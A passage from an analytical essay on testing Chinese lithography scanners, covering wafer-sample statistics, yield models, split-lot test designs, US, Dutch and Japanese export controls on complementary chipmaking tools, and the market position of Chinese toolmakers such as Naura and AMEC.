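| Poor tools throughout | 3 nm | 1 nm | 12.25 nm² | about 770 |

The comparison needs nearly four times as many wafers on the line with poor tools. At 42 wafers a day, the combined pace of all ASML's NXE:3100 machines in their first years, it would take ten days on the good line and more than five weeks on the poor one. Those times are for a single adjustment, and a new scanner needs a great many.

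Fabs process wafers in lots and batches, so real wafers are not independent, and both lines need more of them. The size of the shift matters even more. If the adjustment moves the average by 2 nm instead of 0.5 nm, the good line needs about 13 wafers per group and the poor line about 48, both easy to supply. Poor tools therefore add little time early on, when a scanner's faults are large, but far more later, when engineers are trying to remove the last nanometre of error.

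### Yield as a test

Engineers can also judge a scanner by how many working chips it makes. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that one defect is enough to ruin a chip:

Y = exp(−A × D)

In the Poisson model, Y is the yield, A is the area of the die (one chip on the wafer) and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

In another example with invented figures, engineers halve the scanner's defects on a large die of 6 cm², from 0.05 to 0.025 per cm². If the other steps add 0.05 defects per cm², the yield rises from about 55 to 64 per cent. With the same 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power as before, the engineers need about 480 dies per group to detect the improvement. If the other steps add 0.30 defects per cm², the yield rises only from about 12 to 14 per cent, and the engineers need about 4,600 dies per group. A 300 mm wafer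 holds roughly 90 dies of this size, so they need five or six wafers per group in the first case and about fifty in the second.

The weaker line needs so many because most of its dies would fail anyway. A die that has both a lithography defect and an etching defect still fails if only the lithography defect is removed. How close SMIC comes to either case depends on yields that outsiders can only estimate.

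In reality, defects tend to come in clusters. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* notes that the Poisson model is far too pessimistic about large chips for this reason, since several defects often fall on the same die and leave others intact. The usual alternative is the negative binomial model, which *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also uses:

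Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering. With α set to 2, the yields in the example are higher, but the scanner's improvement raises them less. Engineers then need about 650 dies per group on the cleaner line and 8,600 on the weaker one. They need even more dies if the clusters cover whole regions of a wafer, because neighbouring dies then tend to fail together.

Yield is a poor way to find a scanner's faults on a production line with weak surrounding tools. When they can, engineers measure overlay and line width directly, and use yield only to find faults that those measurements miss.

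### Splitting a lot between two scanners

Both calculations assume that engineers compare wafers without controlling for anything else, but competent engineers would design a better test. Wafers usually travel through a fab in lots of 25. A Chinese fab that owns ASML immersion scanners can expose one layer of half the wafers in each lot on a domestic scanner and the same layer of the other half on an ASML scanner, then keep the lot together for every other step. If a deposition tool runs badly that day, it affects both halves equally, and the effect cancels out in the comparison.

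If nine-tenths of the poor line's process variance is common to all the wafers in a lot, a split lot removes that part and leaves 0.9 nm² of the original 9. The number of wafers needed per group then falls from about 770 to 260, not far above the 210 that the good line needed without splitting. The nine-tenths figure is also invented, and the reduction is much smaller if a tool treats each wafer in a lot differently.

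Measuring the pattern in the resist, before etching, keeps the etcher from affecting the comparison. According to Graphien (2023), in *Litho World & Commerce*, a pseudonymous account by someone with decades in the chip industry, fabs already measure overlay this way, and if the error is too large they strip off the resist, coat the wafer again and repeat the exposure. A developer could use the same procedure to expose a wafer on one scanner and then the other, which would also remove most of the effect of differences between wafers.

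If the etcher's effect is steady, engineers can also measure it once and subtract it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2017), in *High-Volume Manufacturing Device Overlay Process Control*, tracked the gap between overlay in resist and overlay after etching at SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker. For one layer, they measured 46 wafers over five months, at 2,265 points on each, and the gap hardly changed. For another, it jumped once in four months, presumably after someone serviced a process tool. Occasional jumps do little harm if engineers notice them quickly, but a line whose tools often need repair would probably have more jumps.

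Simple test structures made in short loops also help, because fewer tools can add errors to them. Brunner and colleagues believe nearly any silicon line could make their stressed wafers. For immersion DUV, a developer therefore loses much less information to weak etching and deposition tools than the simple variance model implies.

### What a split lot cannot show

Comparing a domestic scanner with an ASML scanner is somewhat unfair to the domestic one if an ASML scanner printed the layer beneath. The domestic scanner then has to match another company's machine, while the ASML scanner may only have to match itself. Overlay error is smallest when one machine prints both layers, and it nearly doubles when a wafer moves between matched machines, according to Graphien. Engineers can correct for this bias by testing every combination of the two machines, but that takes more wafers.

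If two scanners each expose half of a lot and the etcher destroys the finest lines on both halves, the scanners look equally bad, and testing more wafers will not reveal a difference between them. The machine's developer also has to expose a large area to find rare defects, however closely it matches the wafers in the two halves.

The comparison is hardest for EUV, the subject of AI Futures Project's claim, because no Chinese fab has an ASML EUV machine to expose the other half of the lot. A fab could print the same layer by multipatterning on immersion scanners, but those wafers would go through extra deposition and etching steps, so the two halves would no longer match. The developer can instead expose half a lot on its own EUV machine before an adjustment and half after it. This works for a change of settings that takes minutes. If engineers have to replace a mirror or rebuild the light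 source, the second half may wait for weeks, and the Albany data suggest that waiting can itself cause defects.

### Why metrology may matter most

Good metrology saves a larger share of the wafers when engineers split their lots. Without splitting, in the table above, it reduces the poor line's requirement only from about 770 wafers to 710, while good process tools reduce it to 270. Splitting leaves only 0.9 nm² of process variance, against 1 nm² from metrology, so replacing the poor metrology then reduces the requirement by nearly a quarter, from 260 wafers per group to about 200.

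Metrology also lets engineers correct for other tools' errors without replacing the tools. Brunner and colleagues measured each wafer's shape before both exposures and used the change to predict the overlay error. On the wafer with the stressed centre, the prediction accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. The measurement takes less than a minute, and engineers can make it before and after any step they suspect. With such an instrument, they could subtract much of the error that an uneven film causes and see more clearly how much comes from the scanner. KLA sells such instruments and benefits when measurement is seen as the weak point, although the paper's lead authors were IBM engineers.

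Measuring more wafers reduces random error but not bias. If a microscope makes every line appear 1 nm too wide, the average of a thousand wafers is still 1 nm too wide. This does no harm in a split lot as long as the bias is the same for both halves. But two scanners may leave lines with differently shaped sides, and the measured width may depend on that shape. Overlay marks pose a similar problem because they are much larger than the features of the circuit. A scanner's lens may print the two differently, as Allgair (2003) points out, so a good reading on the marks does not prove that the circuit is in the right place. To check, engineers need an instrument that can measure the circuit itself.

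One metrology tool can serve many steps, so losing access to a good overlay tool or electron microscope weakens nearly every test of the scanner. Different materials need different etching and deposition tools, so losing one etcher affects only the layers that need it. But a developer also needs fewer metrology tools. According to Graphien, these tools have eight-figure prices, and fabs cannot afford to measure everything because extra measurements require more tools. A test line that processes a few dozen wafers a day could manage with a handful of imported or older instruments.

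## What the controls on deposition, etching and metrology cover

The third premise of the argument about testing is that export controls cover the tools a Chinese scanner developer needs. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands require exporters to get a licence before selling certain chipmaking tools to China, and the American rules also apply to some tools made in other countries. The premise is largely true of American equipment, because US law treats testing a prototype scanner as a restricted use in itself. It is less true of Japanese and Dutch equipment, because those governments rely mainly on lists of advanced tools.

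The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They apply only to goods, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it, and to foreign products that have enough American content or, in some cases, depend on American technology. An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, what the buyer will use it for, or who the buyer is.

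### Three rounds of American rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3B090 to its control list, covering tools essential to making advanced chips. It also introduced end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for. According to the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), one applied to items for making advanced chips in China and another to items for developing or making chipmaking equipment there. The restrictions on equipping scanner developers and advanced fabs therefore both date from October 2022.

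In October 2023 the Bureau moved the tools in 3B090 to two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002, and added more tools. It also answered 43 public comments. One commenter pointed out that 3B090 covered tools that deposit cobalt by electroplating but not by electroless plating, which needs no external current, and the Bureau added electroless plating. Many other commenters warned that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts to escape the rules.

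In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the third round of controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule created further entries, including 3B993 and 3B994, and extended US licensing to many tools made abroad. Capacity's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment* reports controls on 24 types of equipment. The Bureau also added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that exporters need a licence to supply.

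Two later amendments concern AI chips rather than the tools for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licence policy for certain chips in January 2026. In November the Bureau restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

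### The lists of tools

Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced tools to any Chinese buyer. These tools are listed in parts of export control entry 3B001 and one part of entry 3B002, which define them by technical thresholds. One threshold concerns gaps in the metal that fills the tiny holes between a chip's layers, which obstruct the current. The 2022 entry covered chemical vapour deposition tools that can fill these holes with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up and leave no gap larger than 3 nm. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to remove tungsten, arguing that foreign companies sold similar tools and that fabs also used them for older chips.

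The etching tools in 3B001 include those that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers need them for a transistor design that the leading companies adopted only after the 5 nm node. Engineers testing a scanner can make the simple metal wires of a short loop without these tools.

Entry 3B993 is more relevant to testing because, besides deposition and etching tools, it includes inspection tools that find very small defects and metrology tools that measure overlay. But the countrywide licence requirement in the December 2024 rule does not cover 3B993 or 3B994, so exporters need a licence for these tools mainly when the use or the buyer is restricted. The same is true of most older equipment, which falls under entries such as 3B991. A scanner developer could therefore buy many of the instruments it needs if the United States relied on its countrywide list alone.

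### Tools for an advanced fab

The end-use controls are in section 744.23 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under paragraph (a)(2), an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to US rules that will help to develop or make chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. This includes items that are neither advanced nor on the control list, such as an ordinary pump.

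The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines a logic chip, the kind that processes data, as advanced-node if it comes from a process of 16/14 nm or less, or if its transistors are not flat. This includes both the 14 nm and 7 nm classes, so the law covers more fabs than AI Futures Project's argument is about. A conventional 28 nm chip has flat transistors and falls outside the definition.

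Flash memory chips count as advanced if they have 128 layers or more. For DRAM, the working memory of computers, the Bureau has broadened the definition since December 2024. Its rule that month covered memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres and densities above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. By August 2026 the Bureau had changed these limits to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added chips with more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon. These limits matter for testing because memory fabs also use immersion scanners and could test a Chinese prototype.

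The law treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can make 7 nm chips in one building and import tools for 28 nm chips into another. If the buildings are connected so that chip production can run across both, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to treat them as one facility unless they can show otherwise. If an exporter does not know which chips a fab makes, it needs a licence for any chipmaking equipment on the control list. Fuller says SMIC obtained advanced tools through its older plants, and these two rules leave it fewer opportunities to do so.

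A research line is harder to classify, because paragraph (a)(2) applies where production of advanced-node chips "occurs", and a fab still developing a 7 nm process could argue that production has not begun. The Bureau can settle such doubts by informing exporters that particular shipments need a licence. In April 2026 it wrote to several toolmakers about two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). One of the facilities, Fab 6 in Shanghai, officially makes 28 and 22 nm chips, but Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali had begun developing 7 nm chips there in 2025 with help from SiCarrier. The other facility was believed to be still under construction.

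### Tools for developing a scanner

Paragraph (a)(4) of section 744.23 matters most for testing scanners. It requires a licence for any item on the control list that is subject to US rules and that the exporter knows is meant for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. It refers to nearly all the equipment entries, so it applies whether the buyer is working on an EUV machine, an immersion machine or an older type. It also covers components, so a company developing only a light source, such as Langdao Silex, can fall under it without having a chip production line.

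The paragraph covers a scanner's testing only as far as that testing counts as "development". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines development as all stages before serial production, and its examples include "assembly and testing of prototypes" and "pilot production schemes". On a plain reading, an electron microscope that measures wafers from a prototype scanner and an etcher that turns the prototype's resist patterns into wires are both items for developing that scanner. An American seller needs a licence for either tool, even for an old model and even if the customer is not on the Entity List.

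This covers resist exposures and short loops in a developer's own laboratory. If the developer sends its wafers to a 7 nm fab for a full flow, paragraph (a)(2) already restricts the equipment there. But an older fab that buys a finished Chinese scanner to produce 28 nm chips is using a scanner, not developing one, so it can often import etchers and overlay tools for that line without a US licence. The scanner's maker can then learn from months of production results.

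If the scanner in the older fab is still a prototype, paragraph (a)(4) applies to tools meant for testing it, but only if the exporter knows or has reason to know about the tests. A supplier that receives an ordinary order for a 28 nm line may have no reason to know about them.

The fab may also begin the tests years after its tools arrive. US law treats a change of end use within a country as a transfer, which can require a new licence. A Chinese fab that bought an American etcher to make 28 nm chips might therefore need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security before using it to test a scanner. If the fab did not ask, the Bureau would probably not find out. In 2023 a commenter warned that Chinese fabs could resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. The Bureau replied that suppliers usually have staff on site and that some licences require Chinese import certificates.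 Those measures might reveal that an etcher had moved to another site, but they would be less likely to reveal a scanner test, because the etcher would look much the same whichever scanner had exposed its wafers.

Paragraph (a)(4) also covers indirect supply. For example, an American company needs a licence to sell a sensor to a foreign toolmaker if it knows that the sensor will go into a machine for testing a Chinese scanner, even if the toolmaker needs no licence for the machine. The paragraph also applies when a Chinese company develops its scanner in another country.

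### Licences and exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses licences under section 744.23 for Chinese companies. It normally approves them for companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, so a South Korean memory maker's fab in China is much more likely to get a licence than a Chinese company's fab. If a foreign product does the same job and needs no US licence, the Bureau considers the application case by case. An American maker of overlay tools could therefore cite an unrestricted Japanese competitor as a reason for approval, which means that gaps in allied controls can weaken the American ones.

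Almost no licence exceptions apply. A temporary general licence lets American and allied toolmakers continue having less sensitive parts made in China, but it doesn't help a Chinese company that is developing its own scanner. The Bureau last extended the licence for such parts in December 2024, until 31 December 2026.

The December 2024 rule also created an exception for restricted fabs that do not currently make advanced-node chips. One company was initially eligible. Suppliers may use the exception to ship older equipment, except items under 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 or 3B994. They must notify the Bureau 45 days before shipment, report each installation and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced-node chips. The yearly confirmation does not cover the origin of the fab's scanners.

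### Named buyers

SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, SMEE since December 2022 and SiCarrier since December 2024. Exporters need a licence to send them anything subject to US rules, even a standard seal or cable that has no entry of its own on the control list. For these companies, the Entity List therefore covers slightly more than paragraph (a)(4).

A listing does not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which applies the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that is at least 50 per cent owned by them. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027. China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade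 Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

Until the Affiliates Rule takes effect, SiCarrier's listing does not by itself restrict sales to its subsidiary Yuliangsheng. The rule would not cover the state-owned Aishengna unless listed companies held at least half of its shares. But paragraph (a)(4) applies to any scanner developer in China, listed or not. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns exporters to investigate a new customer whose managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company. Aishengna could well fit that description because it has teams from SMEE.

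### Tools made in other countries

A foreign-made tool usually comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value (the threshold for sales to China). A foreign direct product rule depends instead on the technology behind the tool. Under the two rules of December 2024, a tool can be covered if it is the product of certain American technology, or if it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Nearly all chip factories do, so the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to treat a single chip in a tool as a warning sign that the tool is covered.

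One of the two rules applies to the advanced tools on the countrywide list, whoever the Chinese buyer is. The other applies to nearly all chipmaking equipment, including specially designed parts, but only if the transaction involves a buyer marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The Bureau marks companies this way if they support, or could support, advanced chipmaking in China. Sales to these companies are exempt from paragraph (a)(2) of section 744.23, because the Entity List already requires a licence for the same items, but not from paragraph (a)(4).

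Both rules largely exempt exports from a group of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, since those governments can control the equipment themselves. The place of export matters as well as the company's nationality. A Japanese company generally does not need a US licence to ship a 3B993 metrology tool from Japan to a Footnote 5 buyer, but it does need one to ship the same tool from a plant in Malaysia.

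American toolmakers have foreign plants too. After the letters about Hua Hong, McGuire told Reuters that the measure would have no effect unless it covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

### Engineers and maintenance

In October 2022 the United States also restricted work to install and repair tools. An American citizen, resident or company needs a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment is not subject to US rules. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* notes that for chipmaking equipment on the control list, a licence is also needed if the person does not know whether the fab is advanced. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the restriction for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

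Maintenance can also be illegal because of how a machine reached its owner. A supplier with reason to think someone exported a machine without a necessary licence must resolve the doubt before servicing or upgrading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a similar warning about machines that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

### Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirements in September 2023. They cover immersion scanners and some tools for atomic layer deposition and for growing crystalline films. The Dutch company ASM International is a leading supplier of atomic layer deposition tools. In April 2025 the Dutch government added certain metrology and inspection tools. This directly affects scanner testing, because ASML makes overlay metrology and electron-beam inspection tools as well as scanners.

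Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. These include tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and heat treatment, but the inspection entry covers only tools that examine EUV masks. In 2024 Japan added a class of electron microscopes that can build up detailed images of whole circuits. Many instruments that measure lines or overlay on ordinary test wafers fall outside both descriptions.

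Both countries also have catch-all rules for unlisted goods, but these concern weapons and military uses. Neither has an equivalent of paragraph (a)(4), which restricts ordinary tools if they will help develop chipmaking equipment. Before the 2023 rule, a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that no ally had imposed similar end-use controls for chips. In February 2026, senior members of two US House committees were still asking the government to press allies for countrywide controls on all equipment and components that China cannot make itself, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

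### Five sales

An American company needs a licence to supply an advanced etcher to SMIC's 7 nm fab on several separate grounds: the etcher may be on the countrywide list, the fab makes advanced-node chips, and SMIC is on the Entity List. The Bureau would almost certainly refuse the licence. If the company built the etcher in Malaysia, the foreign direct product rules could still apply. If a Japanese company exported a similar etcher from Japan, the Japanese government would generally decide whether to allow it. Japan also restricts advanced etchers but defines them by technical thresholds.

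An older American etcher for a 28 nm fab may need no licence if neither the fab nor its owner is on the Entity List, no advanced-node chips are made in the building, and the exporter has no reason to expect a restricted use. If SMIC owns the fab, the exporter needs a licence because of the buyer, though the application is more likely to succeed than one for the 7 nm fab. An exporter that learns the etcher is for testing a prototype scanner needs a licence under paragraph (a)(4). Sales to 28 nm fabs are probably the most useful gap in the rules for developers of immersion scanners.

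An American deposition tool on the control list, however old, needs a licence under paragraph (a)(4) if it is for a scanner developer's laboratory. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence. It makes little difference whether the buyer is SMEE, which is on the Entity List, or a new company that is not.

The rules are least certain for a Japanese-made measuring tool sold to the same laboratory. If the tool is not on Japan's list and its maker ships it from Japan, the sale may need no licence from either government. If more than 25 per cent of the tool were controlled American content, US rules would cover it and paragraph (a)(4) would apply. Even below that threshold, an American supplier of a listed component would need a licence if it knew where the finished tool was going, but a supplier that sells hundreds of identical parts a year is unlikely to know. A test laboratory needs only a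 few instruments, so even a small gap in the controls matters.

Whether a spare part for an installed machine needs a licence depends mostly on where the machine is. An American part for an etcher in an advanced fab needs one, even if it is an ordinary seal. If the etcher were in an unlisted developer's laboratory, paragraph (a)(4) would not cover the seal if it had no entry on the control list, but a specially designed part would probably need a licence. Most parts for machines in an unlisted 28 nm fab need no licence, unless the machine arrived illegally. Japanese and Dutch suppliers are freer to maintain machines they have already sold. The lawmakers who wrote to the government in February 2026 also asked for restrictions on servicing equipment in Chinese fabs, since the machines cannot keep running without maintenance.

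## How much suitable equipment China has

The argument that export controls limit testing fails if Chinese engineers can get adequate complementary tools despite the controls. Chinese fabs already own many foreign tools, and Chinese companies now make most kinds of etching and deposition tools. These tools are probably enough to test an immersion DUV scanner. The argument is stronger for EUV at 5 nm and beyond, because there is little evidence that Chinese etchers and measuring instruments can handle such fine patterns.

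### Foreign tools in Chinese fabs

In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published sales figures from the five leading toolmakers. Customers in China paid them $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, which was 39 per cent of the companies' revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. The total for complementary tools was smaller, because the $38 billion includes maintenance and ASML's scanners.

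During its 11-month investigation, the committee asked the companies for data from 2022 to early 2025, assumed the answers were accurate, and added corporate records and public sources. It did not look for illegal sales, so its figures cannot show how much equipment reached China in breach of the rules.

All five toolmakers had the same five "restricted" Chinese companies among their 30 largest customers in China. They included SMIC and China's largest maker of flash memory, YMTC. The committee calls a company "restricted" if it or a known affiliate is on any of three US government lists. One of those lists only limits investment, so many of these sales needed no licence. The US added some of the buyers to a list only in December 2024, after they had bought their tools.

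Two of the five, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, belong to the same Shenzhen state investor as Pengxinwei (PXW), a fab that works with Huawei, and SiCarrier, the parent of the scanner developer Yuliangsheng. The committee expects these fabs to use their foreign tools to help SiCarrier improve its own. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article critical of the controls, reports that SiCarrier already tests its tools at PXW. A few good etchers and microscopes in a sister company's fab may matter more to Yuliangsheng than the national total. But PXW is not yet a strong test line, since the article predicted that the Huawei group would struggle in 2026 even with 14 nm chips.

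Chinese companies also bought tools well before they needed them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases of tools and spare parts. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, infers that many of the tools had probably not yet been installed. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling a month later. Chinese fabs could therefore keep installing foreign tools for some time after a supplier stopped shipping them.

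### Gaps and enforcement

The committee found that much of the buying was possible because the American countrywide list covers only a few dozen kinds of tool. A Chinese fab can legally buy many other tools for making 28 nm chips, and those tools may later end up in a more advanced line. The committee also criticised Japan and the Netherlands for not matching the American restrictions on named companies, and the United States for licensing some sales to SMIC even after listing it.

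*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described another gap in the controls. American toolmakers were supplying China from plants in Malaysia and Singapore, whose products the rules of the time often did not cover. The analysis also found restricted fabs next to, or even connected to, unrestricted fabs that could import freely. It estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and that more than half of the equipment came from American companies.

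The American rules of December 2024 restricted some exports to China from plants outside the United States, but an unlisted 28 nm fab could still import most tools from those plants. Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of equipment direct from the United States in 2025, over 34 per cent less than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. This figure excludes what American companies ship from other countries. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes that trade and reports that China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, its other main suppliers, between 2020 and 2025.

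American officials have since acted against individual fabs, for example by sending letters about Hua Hong in April 2026. This can stop a fab from expanding, but the fab keeps the tools it already has, and a test line needs only a few tools.

Foreign tools need spare parts and maintenance. YMTC has had no new American tools and no American servicing since 2022, according to American Affairs, and it is still expanding, so a fab can evidently run for years without its American suppliers. It is harder to know how consistently the tools still perform. An etcher that drifts is a bigger problem for engineers testing a scanner than for those making memory chips to a familiar recipe.

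### The Chinese share of the market

Estimates of how far China has replaced foreign tools differ because they measure different things. Chinese products made up 35 per cent of the equipment in use in China in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as cited in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the share at 23.2 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2021, and forecasts 39 per cent by 2030.

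*中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, states that Chinese products accounted for about 23 per cent of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025 but 35 per cent of their installed machines, because fabs have replaced the easier and cheaper machines first. The installed share's rise of ten percentage points in one year is surprisingly fast. If fabs added a fifth to their stock and scrapped nothing, about 85 per cent of the new machines would have had to be Chinese. The 35 per cent figure may therefore partly reflect recent deliveries rather than all installed machines.

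The figures for each kind of tool vary even more. The table compares two estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share within China with their share of world sales. The world figures come from CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). The estimates for China come from TrendForce, CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), and the Chinese analysis firm Ijiwei, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* (2026).

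| Tools | Share within China (TrendForce, CNews) | Share within China (Ijiwei) | Share of world sales (CSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | above 40% | 50–60% at mature nodes | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Deposition | above 40% | 20–30% | 9.8% |
| Metrology | 25% | – | – |
| Lithography | 18% | below 5% | 0.2% |

The world figures provide a check on these shares. China provided 39 per cent of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024. If it also bought 39 per cent of the world's deposition tools, and Chinese makers sold only at home, their 9.8 per cent of world sales would be about 25 per cent of Chinese purchases. This fits Ijiwei's estimate, so "above 40 per cent" is probably a count of machines. The 18 per cent for lithography cannot be a share of spending. Even if China bought only a fifth of the world's lithography machines, Chinese makers' 0.2 per cent of world sales would be 1 per cent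 of its purchases. The 18 per cent presumably includes many old or simple machines, and so may the 25 per cent for metrology, which comes from the same source.

### Naura, AMEC and Piotech

Naura has the broadest range of any Chinese toolmaker, covering etching, deposition, cleaning and heat treatment. It made more than 60 per cent of the furnaces that SMIC uses for certain heating steps in its 28 nm process, CNews reports. American Affairs reports that Naura has an installed base of 3,000 etch chambers (the sealed compartments where a tool processes wafers) and that its tools are central to multipatterning in China's advanced fabs.

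AMEC is strongest in etching, with about 5,000 etch chambers in use at the end of 2024. It also sells deposition, polishing and metrology tools. By June 2026 more than 8,800 AMEC chambers of all types were running on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC's revenue rose by 36.6 per cent in 2025, to $1.74 billion.

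Piotech specialises in machines that deposit thin films. When YMTC installed more of them, the Chinese share of its plasma deposition tools rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Piotech's revenue in 2025 was about 13 times its revenue in 2020.

Much of this growth followed the American controls. American Affairs argues that AMEC and Naura replaced American suppliers at YMTC, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and so gained production experience that these fabs would otherwise have been slow to give them. CSIS points out that Chinese toolmakers were growing just as fast before 2022, and that the controls also cut them off from American components and expertise. Both effects are probably real, so a Chinese etching tool may improve faster because it has more customers but still be worse than it would have been with American parts.

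The industry also duplicates much of its work. Dozens of Chinese firms are developing equipment for every step, with no major differences between their products, an official of the equipment makers' association said in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). A scanner developer therefore has many suppliers of ordinary tools, but this does little to help it find exceptional tools.

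### Fitness for 7 nm and 5 nm

A large share of purchases does not prove that a tool can make advanced chips. In late 2024 CSIS found that Chinese equipment was almost entirely limited to older nodes. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* reported in April 2026 that leading Chinese companies had early tools capable of 7 nm. But the five big foreign toolmakers still control more than 90 per cent of the market for equipment below 7 nm, according to TrendForce, partly because most fabs working below 7 nm are outside China and have little reason to buy from a Chinese supplier.

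In March 2026, a 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment was still one of China's goals for 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). SMIC's 7 nm lines combine Chinese and foreign tools, and any scanner tests there benefit from both.

Memory fabs are further along, though accounts of YMTC conflict. American Affairs says that the company has an entirely Chinese line for advanced flash memory and that its third fab will reportedly use only Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware reports only that the third fab has passed the government's informal target of 50 per cent Chinese tools. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reported in November that YMTC was aiming for 70 per cent and still depended on foreign equipment for advanced memory. American Affairs was probably too optimistic, since YMTC would be unlikely to set a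 70 per cent target if it could already equip a whole fab with Chinese tools.

How good the tools must be depends on the test. Patel and colleagues considered the etching of insulators and copper a mature technology and expected AMEC to take that business from the American companies regardless of the export rules. A short loop that makes fairly coarse copper wires uses this kind of etching. In 2024 they saw no viable Chinese supplier for some advanced steps, such as the very cold etching that cuts deep holes in flash memory, but a scanner developer doesn't need that kind of etching.

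Etching with the thin resist used in EUV is harder. TrendForce reports that AMEC has shown tools for 5 nm and below, and that one of them entered validation at TSMC. CNews, drawing on the same Chinese press reports, makes the stronger claim that the tool passed TSMC's checks. Either way, AMEC would gain valuable experience, because TSMC can give it wafers printed by an ASML EUV machine and no fab in China can. American Affairs mentions reports from 2025 that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm fabs.

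If AMEC loses that access, its engineers will have to tune their etcher for EUV on wafers patterned by the Chinese scanner, which the etcher is supposed to help test. When the lines come out badly, the engineers won't be able to rely on either machine as a check on the other. In the meantime, they can practise on equally fine lines made by multipatterning, but those lines start from a thicker resist than EUV uses.

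Chinese toolmakers, like scanner developers, have trouble getting access to fabs. TrendForce calls the lack of close feedback between Chinese toolmakers and fabs the critical barrier to qualifying tools for advanced chips. Qualifying an etching or deposition tool on a leading-edge line normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese toolmakers can shorten the process where a fab also owns a foreign machine. Patel and colleagues describe fabs that run the same experiments on the two machines side by side to calibrate the Chinese one against the foreign one.

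### Metrology and inspection

Chinese metrology and inspection tools are catching up more slowly. Yole Group describes etching, deposition and polishing as being in a "rapid substitution phase" but says only that metrology and inspection continue to advance steadily. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) reports a significant gap with the world's leaders in advanced metrology and inspection. American Affairs is more positive, saying that Chinese metrology tools work well with multipatterning. None of them gives the measurement error of Chinese instruments on fine lines or small overlays, which would be the most useful figure.

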